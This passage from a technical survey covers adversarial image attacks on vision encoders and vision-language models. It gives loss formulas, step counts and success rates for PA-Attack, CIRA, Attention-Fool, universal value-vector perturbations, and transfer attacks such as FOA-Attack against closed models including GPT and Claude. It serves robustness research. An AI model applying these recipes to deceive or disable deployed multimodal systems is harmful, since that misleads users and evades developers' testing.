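| Least similar single image | 96.3 | 95.2 | 50.2 | 80.6 |
| Average of the guidance images | 95.1 | 94.1 | 56.2 | 81.8 |
| Most similar prototype | 95.2 | 96.1 | 53.4 | 81.6 |
| Least similar prototype | 96.5 | 95.7 | 56.4 | 82.9 |

The single most similar image is the only bad choice of target, because moving towards it conflicts with moving away from the clean tokens. The plain average of the guidance images needs no clustering and comes within 1.1 points of the full method.

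The average works well for a geometric reason. If the average has about the same length as the clean token, the best direction for the attacked token is the average minus the clean token. This reverses whatever distinguishes the image from other images, much as the Task-Agnostic Attack does.

The content of the guidance images also matters little. In its supplement, *PA-Attack* builds prototypes from scanned documents or science diagrams instead of COCO photographs. The average reduction on COCO, Flickr30k and TextVQA was 91.1% with documents, 92.0% with diagrams and 92.8% with photographs.

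When clustering used 2,048 PCA dimensions instead of 1,024, the average reduction over three tasks fell from 74.4% to 70.7%. That is slightly below the 71.0% for an attack with no prototype, although the researchers write that every setting beat that baseline. The drop is puzzling because PCA affects only which images the attacker groups together, and grouping hardly matters if a plain average does almost as well. Differences of a few points in these tests, each on 500 samples, may therefore be due to chance.

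### Weights from the class token's attention

PA-Attack also gives the tokens different weights. While the encoder processes the image, the class token pays some attention $a_j$ to each patch token in every layer. The attacker takes these values from a middle layer, averages them over the heads, and converts them to weights:

$$w_j=\frac{e^{a_j/T}}{\sum_{k} e^{a_k/T}},\qquad T=\tfrac{1}{20}$$

Unless the class token concentrates its attention heavily on a few patches, these weights differ little and the attack targets all the patches. The attention values add up to at most one, so with 576 patches the average is below 0.2%. A token that receives 1% of the attention gets $e^{0.2}$, or 1.22, times the weight of a token that receives none, and a token that receives 10% gets 7.4 times the weight.

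The attacker uses the class token only to compute the weights before a run of PGD steps, then holds the weights fixed during the run. No term in the loss rewards a change in the class token.

The weighted loss in *PA-Attack* has a sign error. The formula puts a minus sign in front of the whole sum, but the algorithm then moves the pixels in the direction that raises the loss. Taken literally, this would keep the tokens close to their clean values and push them away from the prototype. The form that agrees with the unweighted loss and with the algorithm's steps is

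$$L=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N} w_j\Big[-\cos(z_j,\tilde z_j)+\lambda\cos(\tilde z_j,p_j)\Big]$$

The attack runs for 50 steps with weights from the clean image. The attacker then passes the altered image through the encoder, computes new weights from the resulting attention, and runs another 100 steps. The weights are updated because the attack itself shifts the class token's attention, which the researchers say moves towards backgrounds and distracting objects. Using more than two stages brought only marginal gains.

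Attention from the middle layer gave a stronger attack than attention from the final layer. The researchers suggest this is because middle layers keep more information about objects, and work on making models faster supports this explanation. *SPIDER* (2026) took the quarter of tokens with the most attention in CLIP's 24-layer encoder and measured how well they covered the key objects in 100 images. Coverage was 11.3% at layer 1, 29.7% at layer 12 and 15.8% at layer 24. *FoPru* (2024) found that over 80% of the attention in deep layers falls on less than a quarter of the tokens, whereas attention in shallow layers is spread fairly evenly.

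However, attention is an imperfect measure of importance. *SinkPruner* (2026) reports that peaks in the class token's attention often fall on high-norm background tokens, so attention-based weights would direct the attack towards patches with little local content. Attacking these tokens may still be useful, since they can hold a summary of the whole image, but *PA-Attack* does not report how much of the weight goes to them.

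Some encoders have no class token to supply the weights. For these encoders, *Beyond Text-Visual Attention* (2024) averages the attention that each patch token receives from all the others. It uses the averages to select which tokens to keep, but an attacker could use them as weights.

### Results on five benchmarks

*PA-Attack* compares attacks by their average percentage reduction over COCO, Flickr30k, TextVQA, VQAv2 and POPE:

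| Model | VEAttack, 2/255 | PA-Attack, 2/255 | VEAttack, 4/255 | PA-Attack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 65.2 | 77.1 | 71.2 | 79.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 67.1 | 77.3 | 72.4 | 79.8 |
| OpenFlamingo-9B | 52.3 | 63.4 | 61.5 | 66.4 |

The 75.1% in the abstract is the average over the three models at 4/255. PA-Attack's lead is larger at the smaller budget, where the plain attack leaves more room for improvement. On LLaVA-1.5-7B at 2/255, PA-Attack lowers accuracy to 8.3% on TextVQA and 33.9% on VQAv2, while VEAttack lowers it to 13.8% and 42.9%.

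More than a third of the 11.9-point lead on that model comes from POPE, where the F1 score falls to 29.6 under PA-Attack and 47.5 under VEAttack. A model that answers "no" to every question has an F1 score of zero but is right half the time if half the true answers are "no". An F1 score as low as 29.6 therefore suggests that the model no longer detects most of the objects it is asked about, but the model is wrong less often than the score implies.

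On OpenFlamingo at 4/255, PA-Attack's lead over VEAttack comes almost entirely from POPE. The two attacks perform almost equally on captions and VQAv2, and VEAttack is slightly stronger on Flickr30k (3.2 against 3.7). OpenFlamingo scores close to chance on POPE even on clean images, so this lead is weak evidence for PA-Attack.

No loss has yet proved best for every task. VT-Attack remains the strongest of the three on VQAv2 at larger budgets. It lowers LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy to 28.3% at 4/255 and 25.0% at 8/255, while PA-Attack lowers it to 32.5% and 31.9%.

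The gains are smaller on newer models. On Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL2-8B, PA-Attack's average reduction was 38.0%, compared with 33.4% for VEAttack and 12.9% for VT-Attack. Most of PA-Attack's lead over VEAttack comes from Qwen3-VL's object-finding score, which fell to 9.8 under PA-Attack and 14.4 under VEAttack. The two attacks differed little on everyday questions, where Qwen3-VL still answered 57.0% correctly after PA-Attack and 58.2% after VEAttack.

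### How much of the gain comes from extra steps

The main comparison gives PA-Attack 150 steps and VEAttack only 100. An ablation on LLaVA-1.5-7B at 4/255 separates the effect of the steps from that of the method. The figures are percentage reductions:

| Attack | Steps | COCO | Flickr30k | TextVQA | VQAv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 100 | 93.8 | 91.9 | 72.8 | 48.4 |
| Prototype | 100 | 95.5 | 94.8 | 76.3 | 52.2 |
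| Weights | 100 | 93.7 | 92.6 | 72.3 | 50.9 |
| Prototype and weights | 100 | 95.3 | 94.7 | 76.6 | 54.2 |
| Plain | 150 | 94.8 | 93.7 | 77.9 | 48.8 |
| Prototype and weights | 150 | 96.2 | 95.5 | 81.1 | 54.4 |
| Prototype and updated weights | 150 | 96.5 | 95.7 | 86.3 | 56.4 |

On TextVQA, the reduction is 13.5 points larger with the full method than with the plain 100-step attack. The extra 50 steps account for 5.1 of these points, the prototype with fixed weights for 3.2, and updating the weights for 5.2. On VQAv2, the extra steps contribute only 0.4 of the 8.0 points, so nearly all of the gain comes from the prototype and weights. On the two captioning sets, the scores are already so low that none of these changes makes much difference.

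The prototype helps on all four tasks, but the weights alone have little effect. At 100 steps, they improve the plain attack by 2.5 points on VQAv2 and 0.7 on Flickr30k, and make it slightly weaker on COCO and TextVQA. This ablation therefore provides more support for giving the attack a target than for avoiding redundant tokens.

Updating the weights has a surprisingly large effect on TextVQA, given how little the original weights achieved. The two accuracies are about 7.0% and 5.1% on 500 questions, so the difference could partly be chance. Repeating the experiment with several random starts would show whether the gain is real.

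The heatmaps in *PA-Attack* suggest that the prototype spreads the changes over many more token positions, and that the weights add a few positions with especially large changes. The additional calculations take little compute compared with backpropagation through the encoder, so PA-Attack's extra compute comes mainly from the 50 additional steps.

### Systems that discard patch tokens

The choice of tokens matters more directly when the system discards some of them to save computation. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models under Visual Token Compression* points out that an ordinary encoder attack optimises its changes over all the tokens, but the language model receives only the ones that are kept. The paper's attack, CAGE, concentrates on tokens that are likely to be kept.

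Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Still There, No Longer Seen*, tested whether it matters which tokens survive compression. They collected images altered by VEAttack that LLaVA-1.5-7B handled correctly with all its tokens but not after compression. They then swapped 7.5% of the kept tokens one for one with discarded tokens. Random swaps corrected 17.4% of the errors, and swaps guided by the correct answer corrected 42.0%. An attacker can therefore cause errors by changing which tokens the system keeps, even if useful tokens are still available.

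The CIRA attack scores each token's priority from the encoder alone, then changes the pixels to reverse the ranking, so that the most important tokens fall to the bottom. A second loss term keeps the directions of these demoted tokens close to those in the clean image, so that the model still works when it receives all the tokens. With a perturbation limit of 4/255 and 100 steps, CIRA caused errors that appeared only after token compression in 20.4% of eligible cases, compared with 5.5% for VEAttack.

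VEAttack is still the more destructive attack overall. Under VEAttack, the uncompressed model failed on 46.0% of the questions it had answered correctly, compared with 6.9% under CIRA. Those failures do not count as errors caused by compression. CIRA has the advantage that a developer who tests only the uncompressed model would notice little wrong.

Li and colleagues also tried a defence that ranks the tokens in four slightly shifted copies of the image and keeps those with the best average rank. The defence reduced CIRA's success rate with one compression method from 18.2% to 3.4%, but an attacker who optimised over the same four copies raised it to 12.7%.

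## Attacking attention weights and value vectors

An attacker can target the attention weights or value vectors inside each layer, rather than the patch tokens computed from them. The attention weights set how much information each token takes from the others, and the value vectors contain that information. The first such attacks, in 2022, targeted image classifiers and still used a classification loss, so the attacker had to know the correct label.

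### Drawing attention to one patch

Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Patch-Fool*, noticed that an ordinary PGD attack hardly changed the attention maps of DeiT-S, a small transformer classifier. Their attack changes only one of the 196 patches but doesn't limit how much its pixels can change, so the altered image contains a visibly noisy square. The attacker picks the patch that receives the most attention in layer 5, then alters it to raise both the classification loss and the attention it receives from all tokens.

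Simply adding the two losses made the attack much weaker. On the larger DeiT-B, the classification loss alone reduced accuracy to 22.1%, but the sum reduced it only to 63.5%. Fu and colleagues then removed the part of the attention gradient that worked against the classification gradient, which brought accuracy down to 19.0%, about three points lower than with the classification loss alone.

*Give Me Your Attention* (Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues, 2022) introduced Attention-Fool, an attack motivated by how little ordinary attacks affect attention weights. The gradient of a classification loss passes through both the attention weights and the values, but in the classifiers tested, the part through the weights was typically about 20 times smaller. This is because softmax output changes very little once one token dominates. A weight of 0.5 changes at a rate of 0.25 per unit of change in its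 score, but a weight of 0.99 changes at only 0.01. Ordinary attacks such as PGD therefore mostly follow the gradient through the values, as if the attention weights were nearly constant.

Attention-Fool avoids the problem by using the scores before the softmax:

$$L_{kq}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{q_j\cdot k_{i^*}}{\sqrt{D_h}}$$

Here $i^*$ is the patch that the attacker controls. Raising this loss makes the patch's key match the queries of all $n$ tokens. The attack uses a smooth maximum to combine the losses from all heads and layers, so a large change in a few heads counts more than a small change in all of them. Another version uses only the class token's query.

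Altering one patch, which covered 0.5% of the image, lowered ViT-B's accuracy from 85.0% to 13.5% when the attack used only the classification loss. Adding the attention loss lowered accuracy to 5.0%, and using the class-token version of that loss instead lowered it to 2.6%.

Lovisotto and colleagues also attacked DETR, an object detector that has no class token, and in some tests used only the attention loss. With a 64 × 64 pixel patch, this lowered one DETR model's detection score from 54.4 to 2.1, while an attack on the detector's output lowered it to 31.8. On another DETR model the attention loss had a much smaller advantage (29.5 against 34.9), and with a smaller patch it had none. An attack on attention can therefore work without a loss on the detector's output.

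### Moving attention away from its clean pattern

Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025), in *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, dispensed with both the label and the visible patch. Their attack makes small changes across the whole image so that each patch attends to different patches than before. The attacker minimises

$$L_{\text{atn}}=\sum_h\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}A_{h,ij}\,\tilde A_{h,ij}$$

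where $A_{h,ij}$ is the clean attention from patch $i$ to patch $j$ in head $h$, and $\tilde A_{h,ij}$ is the attention in the altered image. The sums leave out the class token's row and column. The researchers use the last layer, because earlier layers gave slightly worse results in preliminary tests.

Suppose there are three patches, and the first divides its attention among them as (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), with a negligible amount for the class token. The contribution of this row to the loss, before scaling, depends on where the attack moves the attention:

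| Attention after the attack | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), unchanged | 0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01 | 0.66 |
| (0.33, 0.33, 0.33), spread evenly | 0.27 + 0.03 + 0.03 | 0.33 |
| (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), moved to the second patch | 0.08 + 0.08 + 0.01 | 0.17 |

Minimising the loss thus moves attention away from its clean peak. Silva and colleagues describe the result as orthogonal to the clean attention. Orthogonality would require a product of zero, but softmax weights are always positive, so the product can only approach zero.

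Because the class token is left out, an attack can also lower the result without changing the relative weights of the patches. If the class token receives 90% of the first patch's attention and the rest is split in the same proportions as before, the row becomes (0.08, 0.01, 0.01) and the result falls to 0.066, lower than any in the table.

This matters for a system like LLaVA, which takes its patch tokens from the second-to-last layer. The last layer computes its queries and keys from those tokens, so an attack that moves that layer's attention from one patch to another must change the tokens LLaVA receives. An attack that draws attention to the class token might change little except that token, which LLaVA does not use. Silva and colleagues do not report how much of the attention goes to the class token.

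### The embedding term and its sign

The second part of the loss is the Euclidean distance between the clean and attacked embeddings, $L_{\text{emb}}=\|E-\tilde E\|_2$. The researchers take the embedding from a layer of the encoder but do not specify whether it includes the class token. As printed, the attack minimises $\alpha L_{\text{atn}}+\beta L_{\text{emb}}$, which would keep the embedding close to its clean value. The text describes the opposite aim, so the second term needs a minus sign:

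$$L=\alpha L_{\text{atn}}-\beta L_{\text{emb}}$$

The attacker sets $\alpha$ to 1 and recalculates $\beta$ as $L_{\text{atn}}/L_{\text{emb}}$ at every step, so that the two terms have equal size. The program has to treat $\beta$ as a constant when it computes the gradient. Otherwise $\beta L_{\text{emb}}$ simplifies to $L_{\text{atn}}$, and the embedding has no influence on the attack.

The attack runs for 250 steps with Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step for each pixel. The following table compares the two losses alone and together:

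| Test | Encoder and budget | No attack | Attention | Embedding | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 classification, attack success (%) | ViT-B/16, 2/255 | – | 86.4 | 97.9 | 98.4 |
| Flickr30k caption retrieval, attack success (%) | CLIP ViT-B/16, 2/255 | – | 74.8 | 97.4 | 97.7 |
| COCO captions, CIDEr | CLIP ViT-L, 8/255 | 129.1 | 7.9 | 19.4 | 7.2 |
| ADE20K segmentation, mean overlap (%) | DINOv2 ViT-B/14, 8/255 | 45.0 | 1.0 | 4.4 | 0.9 |
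| NYU-Depth v2, depth error | DINOv2 ViT-B/14, 8/255 | 0.46 | 1.35 | 1.07 | 1.34 |

Retrieval counts as a success for the attacker if no correct caption appears among the top ten. The captions come from BLIP-2.

The embedding loss is stronger on classification and retrieval, and the attention loss is stronger on captioning, segmentation and depth estimation. Silva and colleagues' explanation is that classification and retrieval depend on the overall representation of the image, whereas the other three tasks depend on spatial relations between its parts. Using both losses matches or nearly matches the better single loss on every test, so the severe conflict that Fu and colleagues found does not seem to arise here.

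Some of the differences between the attention loss and the embedding loss are small. On the smaller DINOv2 ViT-S, the depth error was 1.50 with the attention loss and 1.44 with the embedding loss. At 8/255, both attacks nearly eliminated the accuracy of CLIP's zero-shot classifier, leaving 1.0% with the attention loss and 0.1% with the embedding loss.

The attention loss may also have done better on captions because the embedding loss was weak. The embedding loss uses Euclidean distance, which did far less damage to LLaVA's captions than cosine similarity in Mei and colleagues' tests. An embedding loss that uses the cosine similarity of patch tokens might therefore match the attention loss on captions. Silva and colleagues' comparison supports using attention as a target, but it does not show that attention is a better target than patch tokens for spatial tasks.

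### One perturbation for every image

The small-budget attacks described so far compute new pixel changes for each image. A universal adversarial perturbation is a single pattern that an attacker can add to any image. *Doubly-Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2024) presents one designed to work on vision-language models for any image and any question. The paper first called it Doubly-UAP, and the newest version calls it VEV-UAP.

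The attack targets value vectors. If $V_\ell(x)$ stands for the value vectors in layer $\ell$ for image $x$, and $L$ is the chosen set of layers, the attacker looks for the pattern $\delta$ that maximises

$$\frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{\ell\in L}\Big[1-\cos\big(V_\ell(x),\,V_\ell(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

on average over many training images. The procedure is as follows:

1. Take eight training images and compute their clean value vectors in the chosen layers.
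2. Add the same pattern to all eight and compute the value vectors again.
3. Adjust the pattern to increase the average cosine distance between the two sets.
4. Clip the pattern to the budget and continue with the next eight images.

Kim and colleagues trained the pattern on 200,000 ImageNet images, 200 from each class, making three passes for a total of 75,000 updates. The loss uses no labels and nothing from the language model. According to the newest version of the paper, training takes 3.19 hours for LLaVA-1.5's encoder, compared with 20.42 hours for universal versions of attacks that send gradients through the whole model. After that, attacking another image only requires adding the pattern to it.

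The budget is 16/255, four times VEAttack's larger standard budget. The researchers treat changes of this size as imperceptible, but a change of up to 16 levels may well be visible in smooth areas such as sky. The attack also had a meaningful effect at 8/255 in their tests.

*One Perturbation Is Enough* (2025) trains a separate generator network to produce a universal perturbation for models such as CLIP that match images with text. *LAMP* (2026) learns one from the language model's hidden states and attention. LAMP places no constraint on the vision encoder, but the attacker needs access to a language model, which Kim and colleagues' method does not require.

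### Which component and which layers

To choose a target, Kim and colleagues built separate perturbations from attention weights and from value vectors. They divided the 24 layers of LLaVA-1.5's encoder into three groups of eight, and the 39 layers of InstructBLIP's encoder, EVA-CLIP, into three groups of 13. The models then had to name the main object in each image. An attack succeeded if CLIP's text encoder gave the clean and attacked answers a similarity below a threshold. The first version of the paper reports these success rates, in percent:

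| Layers in the loss | LLaVA-1.5, attention | LLaVA-1.5, values | InstructBLIP, attention | InstructBLIP, values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 65.8 | 65.5 | 45.1 | 62.7 |
| Middle | 88.3 | 93.6 | 67.5 | 93.7 |
| Late | 29.7 | 36.2 | 20.4 | 66.4 |
| All | 31.0 | 21.8 | 18.4 | 40.5 |

On LLaVA-1.5, the choice of layers matters more than the choice of component. Attacking values in the middle layers is only 5.3 points more effective than attacking attention weights there, but 57.4 points more effective than attacking values in the late layers. On InstructBLIP, attacking values is clearly more effective than attacking attention weights in every layer group. Attacking both components in the middle layers was less effective than attacking values alone on both models (91.6% and 87.9%).

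Attacking all layers was far less effective than attacking only the middle ones. This is probably because the loss averages over layers, so the attack can make progress in layers that are easy to change but have little influence on the language model's answer.

Further tests with narrower groups of layers favoured the middle-to-late ones. The newest version measures how much each choice of layers changes the language model's hidden states. It uses layers 14 to 17 for LLaVA-1.5, 14 to 28 for EVA-CLIP and 12 to 21 for the encoder of Qwen2.5-VL.

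Pulfer and colleagues found the opposite pattern on DINOv2, where attacks on the middle layers' tokens were weakest and attacks on the last layer's tokens were strongest. The two experiments differ in almost every respect, including the encoder, the budget, the quantity in the loss and whether the perturbation was universal. An attacker therefore cannot assume that the best layer to attack for one encoder and method will be the best for another.

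The small network that processes each token after attention may be another target, though Kim and colleagues compared only attention weights and values. According to *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers* (2025), adversarial changes in ViT-B affect few neurons in the first layers and begin to grow in layers 3 to 8. They spread earlier and more strongly in these small networks than in the attention blocks.

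### What the universal perturbation does to a model

Kim and colleagues adapted earlier attacks on single images to serve as universal baselines. One lowers the similarity between the image embedding and the text embedding of the correct label, and another lowers the similarity between the clean and attacked image embeddings. The first version of the paper gives these accuracies on three question-answering tests, in percent:

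| Attack | LLaVA-1.5: VQAv2 | ScienceQA | TextVQA | InstructBLIP: VQAv2 | ScienceQA | TextVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0 | 73.4 | 61.3 | 75.6 | 54.3 | 32.5 |
| Text embedding | 69.6 | 69.4 | 54.1 | 57.7 | 45.8 | 26.6 |
| Image embedding | 72.1 | 71.8 | 55.4 | 69.9 | 50.6 | 30.1 |
| Doubly-UAP | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 46.8 | 44.6 | 26.3 |

Losing access to the image would not by itself explain LLaVA-1.5's low scores. ScienceQA is multiple-choice, so guessing would score far above the model's 0.7%. In the researchers' examples, LLaVA-1.5 repeats a meaningless phrase instead of answering. The attack has disabled the model's ability to write coherent text as well as its vision, and a user would notice this immediately.

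InstructBLIP kept answering in ordinary language and lost much less accuracy. Doubly-UAP was barely stronger than the baseline text-embedding attack on ScienceQA and TextVQA. Its advantage was clearer on captions, where it succeeded 99.1% of the time, compared with 91.4% for the text-embedding attack and 42.9% for the image-embedding attack.

Kim and colleagues do not say whether the image-embedding baseline uses the class token or the patch tokens. The results show that a universal attack on values is stronger than these baselines, but not that values are a better target than the final patch tokens.

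Plots of the value vectors suggest how one perturbation can work on so many images. In an attacked image, the vectors of different patches become similar. The newest version also reports similarity across images. In layer 23 of CLIP's encoder, for example, the high and low values stay in nearly the same positions whatever the picture shows. The perturbation apparently replaces much of the image's information with its own, so the attacker does not need to find each image's weak points.

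Cosine distance was a clearly better loss for this attack than mean squared error on InstructBLIP (93.7% success against 85.4%) and on LLaVA-1.5's ScienceQA test (98.2% against 33.8%). On LLaVA-1.5's classification test, mean squared error did slightly better (93.8% against 93.6%), although the newest version of the paper describes cosine distance as consistently better.

### Changing selected values

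An attack on values can also target only chosen tokens. *VIP* (2025) restricts the information that these tokens pass to the rest of the encoder by lowering both the attention they receive and the size of their value vectors. Because the two effects multiply, a token's contribution to another token falls to an eighth if the attention to it falls from 0.2 to 0.05 and its value vector shrinks by half. The residual connection still carries the chosen token's own content forward, so blocking its influence on other tokens in one layer does not erase that content.

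An attacker can also move the value vectors towards a chosen target. Mittal, Pandey and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting CroPA*, added a loss for this to CroPA, an attack that makes one altered image produce a chosen text in response to many different prompts. They report that the added loss improved both the success rate and generalisation. CroPA itself took over six hours for 50 images and sends gradients through the language model, whereas *V-Attack* (2025) edits the value vectors towards a chosen concept.

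## Targeted attacks: making one image read as another

Most of the attacks so far are untargeted. Getting one particular wrong answer is much harder than getting any wrong answer.

Targeted attacks are harder than untargeted ones partly because pixel changes of the same size move the patch tokens farther in some directions than in others. Suppose the full pixel budget can move the tokens by 10 units in one direction but only by 1 unit in another. An untargeted attack can use the first direction. If the target image's tokens lie 5 units away in the second direction, a targeted attack cannot reach them. Partial progress also helps a targeted attack less. Tokens halfway between a dog and a lamp may make the model describe a cushion, which is a success only for an untargeted attack.

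### Matching the encoder's output

Zini and colleagues ran both kinds of attack on four vision-language models. For the targeted attack, they stored the encoder's output for a target image and changed the source image to reduce the mean squared error between the two outputs:

$$L=\mathrm{MSE}\big(v(x_{\text{adv}}),\,v(x_{\text{target}})\big)$$

Here $v$ is the encoder. The gradient passes through the encoder alone, a small part of each model.

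The researchers paired 1,000 ImageNet photographs with random target images and ran each attack for 50 steps. The vision-language model then described the altered image in one sentence, and a separate language model judged whether the description matched the target (or, in the untargeted test, differed from the original). The success rates, in percent, were as follows:

| Model | Untargeted, 0.05 | Untargeted, 0.20 | Targeted, 0.05 | Targeted, 0.10 | Targeted, 0.20 |
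|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 99.8 | 99.8 | 41.2 | 47.1 | 45.9 |
| FastVLM-7B | 99.8 | 99.4 | 26.4 | 27.7 | 29.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 93.7 | 97.5 | 9.2 | 20.9 | 25.0 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 93.0 | 97.1 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

Even the smallest budget, about 13/255, is more than three times VEAttack's 4/255. At the smallest budget, untargeted attacks succeeded at least 93% of the time on every model, while targeted attacks succeeded between 2.0% and 41.2% of the time.

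The 2% on Phi-3.5 may be no better than chance. About 120 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are dog breeds, so if the sample covers the classes evenly, around 1.4% of random pairs show two dogs. For such a pair, a judge might accept "a dog on grass" as a match without any attack. Zini and colleagues do not report how often the descriptions of unaltered pairs match.

Quadrupling the budget helped substantially only on Qwen2.5-VL, so something else must limit the attack on the other models. The attack may run for too few steps. Because the pseudocode does not take the sign of the gradient, many pixels may never reach the limit in 50 steps. Alternatively, the language model may not produce the target caption even when the encoder's output is close to the target's.

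On Qwen2.5-VL, the attack took about 100 seconds per image and used 13–16% of the memory on an 80-gigabyte graphics card. An attack through the whole model used 44–47% and ran for over 20 minutes without success.

### A threat image for tasks with few answers

A targeted attack is easier when the later task allows only a few answers. In *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) choose one "threat image" and try to make the encoder give every other image the same output as that one. Any classifier that uses this output should then give all the images the threat image's label, and the attacker doesn't need to know the classes.

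Instead of running PGD on each image, the attacker trains a generator, a network that takes an image $x$ and produces a pixel change $G(x)$ for it. The training loss is

$$L=2\,\|E(x+G(x))-E(x_t)\|_2+\|G(x)\|_2$$

where $E$ is the encoder and $x_t$ the threat image. The first term brings the outputs together and the second keeps the pixel change small.

Most of the experiments use ResNet-18, a convolutional network with no patch tokens, but two use transformers. On a vision transformer trained with DINO's method on CIFAR-10, the attack produced the threat image's label for 52.5% to 99.9% of images, depending on the datasets. On CLIP ViT-B/32, the range was 67.7% to 100%. For both encoders, the rate was lowest when a generator trained on CIFAR-10's small images was used to attack a classifier of animal photographs.

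These rates are far above those of Zini and colleagues, but each classifier had only ten classes. Moving the output roughly into the right region can be enough to get the target label out of ten, but not to get a caption that names the target object out of thousands. Lei and colleagues also do not give a number for their pixel budget or specify which tokens make up the encoder's output. CLIP's usual output comes from the class token, so the CLIP result may not involve the final patch tokens.

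On the ResNet encoders, Euclidean distance was a much more reliable loss than cosine distance, the opposite of what Mei and colleagues found for untargeted attacks on LLaVA. This makes some sense, because a targeted attack has to match the target vector's length as well as its direction. However, the success rate with cosine distance jumped between 0% and 100% from one encoder to another, which looks more like unstable training of the generator than a consistent disadvantage of the loss itself.

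### Matching patches wherever they are

Mean squared error compares patch tokens at the same position in the two images. If the target photograph has a lamp in the top left corner, the attack must produce lamp-like tokens in that corner, even though a caption would mention the lamp wherever it appeared.

Jia, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment*, drop this requirement. Their method, FOA-Attack, is a black-box attack on commercial models, with three CLIP encoders as source models. One part of the loss brings the class token closer to the target image's class token by cosine similarity. The other part matches groups of patch tokens:

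1. Use K-means to sort the altered image's patch tokens into $n$ groups, and take the centre of each group.
2. Do the same for the target image.
3. Compute the cost of matching each centre $a$ in the altered image with each centre $b$ in the target, $C_{ab}=1-\cos(\tilde c_a,c_b)$.
4. Find the cheapest way to match the two sets of centres, and change the pixels to make that matching cheaper still.

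Step 4 is an optimal transport problem. The classic version has piles of earth and holes to fill, and asks how much earth should go from each pile to each hole to keep the total haulage cost as low as possible. Here each centre in the altered image is a pile holding $1/n$ of the earth, and each centre in the target is a hole of the same size. The plan $\pi$ gives the amount $\pi_{ab}$ that goes from $a$ to $b$:

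$$\min_{\pi\ge 0}\sum_{a,b}\pi_{ab}\,C_{ab}\qquad\text{with}\quad \sum_b\pi_{ab}=\frac1n,\quad \sum_a\pi_{ab}=\frac1n$$

Suppose each side has two centres. Matching the first with the first has a cost of 0.2 and the second with the second 0.3, while the two crossed matches have costs of 0.9 and 0.7. The straight plan has a cost of $0.5\times0.2+0.5\times0.3=0.25$ and the crossed plan 0.8, so the attack uses the straight plan and mainly makes those two pairs more similar. FOA-Attack finds the plan with the Sinkhorn algorithm, a fast approximation that also puts a little weight on the other pairs, about 0.4% in this example.

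The grouping also gives small objects more influence. A lamp that covers 20 of 256 patches accounts for 8% of an ordinary average over patches, but a third of the matching cost if its patches form one of three groups.

### Results on closed models

Jia and colleagues used a budget of 16/255 and 300 steps, with 1,000 source photographs and 1,000 random target photographs from COCO. The model under attack described both the altered image and the target, and a language model scored the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. A score above 0.5 counted as a success. The table compares FOA-Attack with M-Attack, which matches only a global feature such as the class token:

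| Closed model | M-Attack, success (%) | FOA-Attack, success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.3 | 75.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 60.8 | 77.3 |
| Gemini-2.0 | 44.8 | 53.4 |
| Claude-3.7 | 8.9 | 15.8 |
| Claude-3.5 | 6.0 | 11.9 |

These rates depend heavily on the threshold. On GPT-4o, FOA-Attack's success rate is 94.8% at a threshold of 0.3, 57.9% at 0.7 and 11.2% at 0.9. Under the scoring instructions, scores above about 0.8 are only for closely related descriptions of the same subject. So in most successes, the model named roughly the right subject but did not describe the target image closely.

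Reasoning before answering did not protect GPT-o3. On 100 images, the attack succeeded against it 81% of the time, the same rate as against GPT-4o.

The apparent benefit of the patch-token term in FOA-Attack may come from a second attempt. The attack starts with three groups of patches and, if it fails, runs again with five. In an ablation on 100 images, removing the patch term lowered success from 81% to 76% on GPT-4o and from 16% to 12% on Claude-3.5, while removing the class-token term lowered it only to 78% and 14%. But when FOA-Attack was limited to its first attempt, it scored 76% and 12%, the same as without the patch term. The second attempt also nearly doubled the running time, from 113 to 217 minutes.

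A later version of the attack, IAU-FOA, gives a cleaner test (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026, *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*). It fixes the number of groups at ten, so there is no second try, and gives the patch term ten times as much weight. Removing the patch term lowered average success on six closed models from 85.5% to 69.2%, with a drop of at least 12 points on every model. This is good evidence that patch tokens help a targeted attack to transfer.

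Ordinary optimal transport has to match every group in the altered image with something in the target, even if the target contains nothing similar. IAU-FOA also relaxes this rule for groups without a good match, which raised average success from 81.2% to 85.5%. Varying the brightness and colour balance of the altered image at each step contributed the most, and without it success was 67.5%.

Both versions adjust the weight of each source encoder during the attack. FOA-Attack gives less weight to the encoders on which it is progressing fastest, while IAU-FOA gives them more. Each paper reports a gain over equal weights, but in the 2026 tests even random weights did slightly better than equal ones (81.7% against 80.0%), so neither rule has strong support.

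On the full set of 1,000 image pairs, IAU-FOA succeeded 69.6% of the time on GPT-5.5, 77.6% on Gemini-3.5-Flash and 82.2% on Claude Opus 4.8. FOA-Attack, rerun on the same pairs, succeeded 35.0%, 34.0% and 58.1% of the time, respectively. In August 2026, the researchers tested IAU-FOA on newer models, and it succeeded 61.4% of the time on GPT-5.6-Sol, 75.6% on Claude Opus 5 and 81.2% on Gemini-3.7-Flash.

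FOA-Attack scored higher on the newer Claude model, but the rerun used a different prompt and five source encoders instead of three, including DINOv2 and the encoder of a small InternVL model. The higher score therefore doesn't mean that Claude has become less robust since version 3.5.

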